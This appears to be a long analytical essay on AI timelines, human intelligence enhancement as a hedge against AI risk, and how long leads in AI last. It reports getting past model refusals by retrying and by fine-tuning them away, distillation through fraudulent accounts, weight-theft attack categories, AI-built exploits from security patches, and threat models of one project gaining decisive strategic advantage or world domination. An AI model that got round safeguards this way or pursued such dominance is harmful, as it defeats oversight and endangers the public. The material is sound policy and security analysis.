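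Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected the superhuman researcher soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November 2026. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives an arrival date in the second half of 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. A fuller model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These methods agree fairly closely, but several rely on recent data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together.

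Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. If any of these forecasts is about right, a child born from an embryo selected now will still be learning to talk when AI overtakes the best researchers.

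Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine in ten professionals, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

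Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. By the experts' estimates, someone who is an embryo today will probably start work before AGI arrives.

The two sets of forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. AI could take over AI research before it could do nearly every office job better and at a reasonable price. But Lifland and colleagues expect a short gap between the two events, so that gap can't explain a difference of more than 20 years between the forecasts.

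The survey also took place in April and May 2026, six months before METR's assessment. Participants expected the best model to manage tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

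That record is a reason to give the shorter forecasts more weight. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI will exist by 2052, because a forecaster can underestimate 18 months of progress and still be right that the last few steps will be slow.

### Whether AI could speed up the biology

AI could plausibly shorten the research that enhancement needs. It could help find the variants that affect intelligence, improve the recipes for turning stem cells into eggs, and detect cells with faulty marks on their DNA. But it can't make a child grow up faster, or show quickly whether a genome unlike any before it produces a healthy adult.

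Suppose that developing iterated selection takes ten years, carrying out ten rounds takes five, and pregnancy, childhood and education take 26, for a total of 41 years. If AI made development ten times as fast, the total would fall to 32 years, and even instant development would leave 31. If AI tutors prepared some of these children to do useful research at 18 instead of 25, that would save another seven years.

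AI might help most with methods for adults, which don't require waiting for a child to grow up. Suppose that finding a good adult method takes 20 experiments in a row, each with six months of preparation and a year of observation, for a total of 30 years. If AI made preparation instant, the total would fall to 20 years, because each experiment would still need its year of observation. If AI also chose experiments so well that ten were enough, the total would be ten years.

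AI that could speed up biology this much would probably also be good at AI research, so if AI development were unrestricted, AI would improve before people did. Faster biology would therefore help people most if governments let scientists use existing AI systems but stopped developers from building more capable ones.

### The case for enhancement despite short forecasts

Benson-Tilsen accepts in *FAQ* that germline methods would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. He uses "AGI" in a stronger sense than the survey does, to mean a system that can reason flexibly and improve itself so well that it would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He still thinks people who worry about such systems should put far more money and talent into enhancing humans.

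One of his reasons is that nobody should be very confident, say more than 80%, that AGI will arrive within 15 years. Developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, and he thinks most of what models can do copies skills that people worked out first. People still learn from far fewer examples and are better at inventing useful new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because its main obstacle is a lack of ideas rather than programmers.

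Both parts of this argument have weakened. A reader replied that reinforcement learning can give models skills that the people who set the tasks never had. And if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI is helping with more than typing. But the same reader offered another reason for a longer wait. Even an AI system that built its own successors might learn deep new skills only as fast as it could train new models, and might improve at that pace for many years before it found a way to learn quickly. So someone can accept that progress is rapid and still think it quite possible that AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense is more than 15 years away.

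He also argues that the field is neglected. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up human enhancement. Donors and researchers rarely check what everyone else is funding. If each decides separately that enhancement is slightly less promising than AI safety, enhancement gets almost nothing, even if they would all agree that it deserved a small share. The taboo around the subject also keeps people away, which he thinks leaves easy opportunities for those who ignore it.

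Benson-Tilsen adds that very short forecasts don't help anyone decide what to do if nothing can be done in the time. He considers alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, far too difficult to solve in five years, and compares it to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in 15 years. He therefore thinks people should work on what could still succeed, by preparing for futures in which AGI takes longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a related argument and includes a scenario in which AI research is fully automated only by the end of 2045. Mowshowitz likewise thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long to help should the crucial events come in 2027, or if it has no fallback should they come later. Enhancement could be part of that fallback, but it would be too late to help in 2027.

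Companies justify building AGI by the abundance it would bring. Benson-Tilsen says a credible plan for getting some of that abundance from cleverer people would also help indirectly, by weakening this justification. He expects the effect to be fairly small, since many developers also want money, power or status.

The usual reply is that people who want help soon should work on methods for adults. He says he would probably leave his own work to join a project on adult methods as large as the Manhattan Project. But he doubts that, without such a project, adult methods would be ready sooner than germline ones. For example, each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in an implant might take several years. Germline methods also have a large market among parents who want healthy children, and he doesn't see a similar market for brain surgery on healthy adults. He admits he could easily be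 wrong about this.

### What it is worth to be ready sooner

Benson-Tilsen estimates the value of faster enhancement with a short calculation. Assume that AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in every year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. If enhanced people could save the world in year 40 instead of year 50, the extra speed would matter only if AGI arrived between those years. With a 10% chance each year, the probability of this is

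0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.0148 − 0.0052 ≈ 1%.

With a 5% chance each year, it is about 5%. The table adds other rates and an earlier pair of dates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI after 26 years | AGI between years 20 and 25 | AGI between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 26% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 0.07% | under 0.0001% |

If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, having enhanced people ready in year 20 instead of year 25 matters in fewer than one case in 1,000. A child who starts work in 2052, about 26 years from now, would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting before AGI arrives. The November forecasts imply an even higher annual chance of AGI for the next year or two.

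But few people are certain of the rate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that it is 30% a year and a 10% chance that it is only 3%. The chance that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 is then about 0.1 × 7.8%, or 0.8%. Using the average rate of 27.3% a year would instead give 0.0003%. Nearly all the value of faster enhancement therefore comes from the possibility that the short forecasts are badly wrong, so Benson-Tilsen's case depends heavily on his argument against confidence.

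The expert survey gives a higher value than his own examples do. It implies about a 20% chance that AGI will arrive between 2050 and 2065, or 1.3% a year. At that rate, having enhanced researchers ready in 2057 instead of 2062 would matter in almost 7% of cases.

All these figures are upper limits on the benefit, because the calculation assumes that:

- AGI always causes a catastrophe if it arrives before enhanced people are ready;
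- enhanced people always prevent the catastrophe if they are ready first;
- work on enhancement doesn't change when AGI arrives;
- extra effort really can bring enhancement forward by ten years.

If AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and enhanced people would have a 25% chance of preventing it, multiplying the 5.2% by 0.2 and 0.25 gives a chance of about 0.26%, or one in 400, of averting a catastrophe. Even that chance would be worth a great deal of money if the catastrophe were human extinction.

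Benson-Tilsen worked out a more detailed version in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). His model assumes that enhanced people can't achieve anything until 20 years after an enhancement method is invented, and that they must then complete ten successive stages of alignment research, averaging two years each. If the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, inventing the method in 5 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 4.2 percentage points, and inventing it in 10 years reduces it by 1.8. He calls the model arguably optimistic because it makes the enhanced group very likely to solve alignment within 50 years.

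### Enhancement during a pause

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with him, call for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an accompanying piece, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they answer "No." They write that someone in 1908 could perhaps have started work on a horse with mechanical parts, but it would not have kept up with the Model T. They expect brain implants to fall behind in the same way, because if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI system could do the same 10,000 times faster with a million computers. They also worry that if scientists began to work out how brains store thoughts, AI researchers might be able to use the partial results before biologists could.

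Yet they think humanity should be enhancing people, because cleverer people might find a way out of the danger. For this to work, enhanced people would have to work out how to build an AI system safely, or how to avoid building one, before anybody built one unsafely. They would not have to think as fast as the AI system. In 2008 Yudkowsky opposed putting off work on AI safety until cleverer people could do it, because AI might arrive first, but a halt would remove much of that objection.

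Benson-Tilsen also supports a pause, and asks what people would do with it. He compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull. If enhancement is the only thing that can remove the danger for good, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Enhanced people might solve alignment, develop better methods of enhancement, work out how to enforce a stricter ban, or make society better at avoiding such risks in general.

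If the pause began in 2027 and lasted ten years, children from embryos chosen now would be about ten when it ended. Unless somebody found a good way to enhance adults, the pause would have to last at least 25 years for these children to grow up and begin research, or 30 to 35 years if it waited for stronger methods.

Over such a period, a ban on large training runs would become harder to enforce. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which applies proven ideas on a huge scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Officials can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but people can do Blue research with ordinary computers and conversation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train when the pause begins, and Blue research reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.3 a year, much less than the present rate. After 25 years, the total reduction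 would be a factor of 1.3²⁵, or about 700, so about 140 chips of the same kind would be enough. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on legal hardware or restrict theoretical research as well.

### Whether cleverer people would speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen had assumed that smarter people would be good for the world. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he says several people then asked him whether smarter people would simply build dangerous AI sooner.

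Bostrom considered the question in *Superintelligence* (2014). Cleverer people would speed up work on AI, on controlling it and on most other technology. If enhancement sped up everything by the same factor, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and nobody would be safer or less safe. Whether enhancement makes people safer therefore depends on what it speeds up most.

Bostrom separates two kinds of danger. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays vulnerable, such as the risk of an asteroid strike before anyone can deflect asteroids. Faster progress reduces it by shortening the exposure. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as the creation of superintelligent AI, and hurrying doesn't reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as safe.

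Enhancement has two opposite effects on the step risk from AI. It leaves fewer years to prepare, but makes the people preparing more capable. Extra time helps most with problems that people solve by trial and error, while extra intelligence helps most with those they have to solve by foresight. Bostrom thought that controlling a superintelligent system would largely require foresight, since the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again, so he leaned towards thinking that enhancement would help. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also concludes that cognitive enhancement could reduce the risk from AI.

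The distinction also helps in judging a long pause. If other dangers, such as engineered diseases, have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, a 25-year pause adds a risk of about 2.5%. On this measure alone, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The best objection to Bostrom's conclusion is in Benson-Tilsen's own list. Like safety research, Blue research depends on foresight and new ideas. Enhancement might speed it up more than almost anything else, and very clever people may find it attractive because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. Red research needs ideas less, but it offers money and status, and it has kept recruiting talented people despite public warnings. Regulation mostly depends on persuading voters and officials, which cleverer researchers might not speed up much. If AI research pulled far enough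 ahead, regulators could lose control of it altogether.

How much this matters depends on what is holding AI back. Today's progress comes largely from bigger training runs and many small improvements, and AI systems now do a good deal of the work. A few thousand enhanced researchers would add little to that. If alignment lacks deep ideas, they could make much more difference there. During an effective pause on large training runs, though, Blue research would be the main route to AGI still open, and cleverer people would speed it up. So a pause would give enhanced people time to grow up, but it would also make their choice of career more important.

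### Values, access and eugenics

Nobody can choose enhanced people's careers for them, and high intelligence doesn't seem to push people strongly towards work on the dangers of AI. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them work on the problem. The figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the whole world has the same average score as the rich countries where test designers set the scale, but the true number is still likely to be in the millions. Several readers feared that enhancement would make people more capable but no wiser, when the main danger already came from capable people who lacked wisdom.

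Benson-Tilsen answers that useful work on these problems takes both intelligence and other qualities, such as judgement and persistence, that nobody knows how to select for. If one person in 1,000 has a suitable combination of those qualities, regardless of intelligence, then 100 enhanced children would probably include none who had it, while 100,000 would include about 100. He therefore wants enhancement to reach a very large number of families. That would take even longer, because enhancement would at first be expensive and produce few children.

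He also considers it unworkable and unethical to enhance only people of good character, so the enhanced population would include some people with bad aims. They would still have human bodies and upbringings, and none of them would be far more capable than all the others, whereas an AI system with bad aims could be, and could also copy itself.

Equal access would be hard to achieve at first. Current polygenic scores work best for people of European ancestry, and only the rich could afford stronger methods when they first became available. One reader of *FAQ* worried that if enhancement stayed expensive, people who couldn't afford it would feel that their children had no chance against enhanced ones, and some would decide not to have children.

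Another reader objected that society has a terrible record with such ideas. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them by force, and Nazi Germany sterilised several hundred thousand. The objection also covered milder forms of eugenics, whose supporters often meant well but promised too much, misunderstood the science and appealed to prejudice. The reader saw the same pattern in present plans to add up small genetic effects.

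Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics is the belief that someone in authority can decide which traits are good and bad for everybody, whereas he wants parents to make their own choices. He agrees that good intentions are not enough, so he proposes legal protection for those choices, research to make the scores work equally well for all ancestries, lower prices, and independent auditors to check that companies don't pressure parents.

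These measures would deal with much of the problem if enhancement spread slowly through an ordinary market. They fit less well with a plan to produce brilliant researchers before a deadline. A government that believed the world's survival depended on having enough such researchers by 2060 would have a strong reason to pay parents, then pressure them, and to steer the children towards particular work. Parents' freedom to refuse would be most at risk if governments accepted this strategic argument for enhancement.

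## How long a lead in AI lasts

Plans that rely on enhanced people take decades, whereas one AI developer's lead over another usually lasts months. While the lead lasts, the developer can delay a release to run more safety tests without losing customers, or help repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. The lead ends when a rival catches up through research, theft or imitation.

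### What six months is worth

Suppose two developers' models improve at the same rate, but one developer is six months behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the leader's horizon is

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

times as long. If they double every seven months, which is closer to the long-run trend, the factor is only 1.8. So when progress speeds up, a follower who stays exactly six months behind still falls further behind in ability.

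The leader's advantage from a horizon 3.2 times as long depends on the length of the jobs, and it doesn't make the leader 3.2 times as powerful. If the leader's model has a horizon of 16 hours and the follower's has one of 5 hours, both will usually manage a job that takes a person ten minutes. If most useful work consists of such jobs, a follower with three times as many chips as the leader will get about three times as much done. On a 16-hour job that nobody can divide, the leader's model succeeds half the time and the follower's much less often, and extra chips may not make up the difference.

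Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), gave further reasons for caution. Doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the share of work it can take over, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also vary widely by type of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and Kwa put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

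The measurements are imprecise too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, since models tend to fail on the same tasks, but a 1.8-fold gap could still be hard to tell from no gap.

### Theft

A developer that trains a breakthrough model can run many copies of it as a large workforce as soon as training ends. Someone who steals the weights can do the same, but still needs chips. With a tenth of the developer's chips, the thief could run about a tenth as many copies, each as capable as the original.

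A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND examines how to prevent such thefts. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 kinds of attack, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defines five levels of security. A company's security level affects how long its lead lasts because a company that can keep out criminals, and so stay ahead of most commercial rivals, may still have no lead over a foreign government that has secretly copied its weights.

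Stolen weights give the thief one finished model. To build the next one, the thief also needs to know how the developer trained the first, and this knowledge is harder to protect. According to a follow-up report from RAND, a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its research insights are spread through code, documents and employees' memories. An insight can leak in a conversation or from a screen that a visitor sees. The report still describes the problem as manageable, and leading developers may already take many of the basic precautions.

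Developers regard such knowledge as part of their lead. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted details from METR's assessment because they might help its competitors move faster. This secrecy also makes it harder for governments to find out how fast AI is improving.

Theft would do much less to close a lead in human enhancement than a lead in AI, because the rival's enhanced children would still have to grow up. A spy could copy a polygenic score as easily as a model's weights, since both are lists of numbers. But if one country's first strongly enhanced children were born in 2040 and a rival stole the complete method in 2045, the rival's first enhanced children would turn 25 in about 2071, six years after the first country's. The rival could persuade some of the first country's enhanced scientists to emigrate, but each of them can work in only one place.

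### Learning from a rival's answers

A rival can also learn from a model without having its weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is a form of distillation, although an outsider normally sees only the text of each answer and not the probabilities behind it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude, over 13 million of them for MiniMax. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half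 its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic argues that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, and that the United States should therefore keep restricting exports of advanced chips. Anthropic competes with all three companies and has long supported those restrictions, so its claim about their progress needs evidence beyond the traffic figures. The volume of text alone doesn't show whether the claim is right. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 30 trillion that a large training run might use. But developers use this kind of data in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a big difference.

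Competitors can copy an ability only after the leader releases it, so imitation is better for staying close behind a leader than for overtaking one. A developer could prevent most imitation by using its best model only inside the company, but it would lose the income from selling access, and outsiders would know less about what the model could do.

### The gap to models anyone can download

The easiest lead to measure is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while people can use a closed one only through services its developer controls.

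Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The average lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

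The lag may be longer than such averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. The private tests are probably a better guide, because public questions can end up in training data and developers can tune their models to them.

The gap matters most urgently in security. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as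 a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI treats the result as weaker evidence than the short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether the gap will keep narrowing. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and open-weight models had not yet matched them. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened, but they give little reason to expect it to disappear.

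All these comparisons use release dates. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead is three months longer than the gap between release dates.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

A few months' lead would matter far more if the leader could use it to stay ahead permanently. Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises his argument that leading projects have historically been between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If AI improves faster and faster, he argued, a project that starts only slightly late may still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

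*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the idea with a growth curve, e^(*tⁿ*), where *n* is greater than 1. Suppose two groups follow the same curve and one is always half a time unit ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, where *n* is 1, the leader stays e^0.5, or 1.65, times as far along forever. If *n* is 2, the ratio at time *t* is

e^((*t* + 0.5)² − *t*²) = e^(*t* + 0.25).

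The leader's advantage grows from 3.5 at time 1 to 190 at time 5, although the follower is never more than half a unit of time behind. This result depends on growth staying that steep, and the evidence that AI progress will keep accelerating is mixed.

A leader might keep its lead even if the rest of the world made more discoveries than it did. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, pointed out that a project can use everyone's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine rivals each make 10 and publish half. The leader gains 57 a year (12 secret and 45 public) and each rival gains 50 (5 secret and 45 public), so the leader pulls further ahead every year, even though the rivals together make 90. If the rivals shared all their secrets with one another, each would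 gain 90 to the leader's 57. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

He also argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If progress became 10 times as fast as it was then, the equivalent lead would be three years, and if it became 100 times as fast, about four months. A six-month lead would match the 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would get far enough ahead. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has likewise suggested that a lead of mere months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

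Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued the opposite in a reply that Katja Grace published with her summary. New technologies usually spread, because their owners make more money by selling them widely than by hoarding them. A small group with better technology also tends to do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. His argument is much weaker for a developer that spends $100 billion a year, which by the same reasoning would need a 100-fold rise.

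One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world if it could defeat the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought a company that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to be able to take the world's resources without serious repercussions.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites historical research suggesting that armies are slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military dominance, and that their strength still depends largely on having enough weapons, such as drones. AI may also improve gradually enough that a country slightly behind can still defend itself. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also predicts smaller first-mover advantages than many people assume, because opponents in a war adapt, which limits what even a perfect intelligence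 could achieve.

For these reasons, a six-month lead doesn't look decisive at the present rate of progress. It could become decisive if progress continued to accelerate, the leader kept its discoveries secret, and its rivals didn't share theirs or use force.

Rivals who expected to fall too far behind to catch up might well use force. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that governments will consider sabotage and even missile strikes on a competitor's AI projects. They could attack even if they were mistaken about the danger, so a government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes ways for the United States to do so, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave.

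### The speed of laws and treaties

Some politicians and companies argue that regulation would make their country lose its lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises their assumption that an early advantage will last. If rivals catch up within months, a government gains very little by giving up safety rules. The argument for deregulation is stronger if a short lead can become permanent, so the dispute over decisive advantage also affects ordinary lawmaking.

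Laws take longer to pass than most of these leads last. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. Even if time horizons double only every seven months, they grow about 50-fold in that time. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. California moved faster with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. At the recent pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

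By January 2026, Kodama, Chen and Xu had written a METR guide to AI regulation for laboratory staff, covering SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But rules for developers do little about models that are already public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that, as of August 2026, the White House's new voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not yet cover open-weight ones. If open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by four to seven months, one as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

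Treaties can take longer still. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968. One of KatjaGrace's readers thought an AI agreement would be easier to break than a nuclear one, because a bomb requires reactors and fissile material, while an AI project might require only some stolen thumb drives. That is true of running a stolen model on a modest scale, but training a leading model now takes a huge number of chips, which are nearly as hard to hide as a reactor.

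Governments can save time by deciding in advance what will happen when a model passes a certain test, or by letting an agency update technical thresholds without a new law. They can also concentrate on the parts of AI development that nobody can copy.

### What remains controllable after release

Chips and data centres are physical objects, so a government can restrict chip sales, inspect large data centres and require permission for large training runs. Controls on the use of a particular model depend on who has its weights.

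| Control | Only the developer has the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use and banning users | Possible | Impossible on private computers |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Possible, unless someone has stolen it | Impossible, since copies remain |
| Training the model to refuse | Helps, but users sometimes get round it | Users can often train the refusals away |
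| Restricting chips | Limits the number of copies | Still limits the number of copies |
| Inspecting large data centres | Can reveal large-scale use | Misses small-scale use |
| Requiring permission for training runs | Can stop the next model | Can stop the next model, but not this one |

The remaining safeguards can be weak. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A long run on the simulated company network also cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

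Once a capable model is public, defenders can no longer control who uses it, so they have to fix weaknesses faster. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Sending out updates sooner would shorten the time in which these attacks work, whichever model the attacker used.

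Restrictions on chips are much less useful against someone who needs only one copy of a model than against someone who wants to run a million copies or train a stronger model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from no more than a year earlier.
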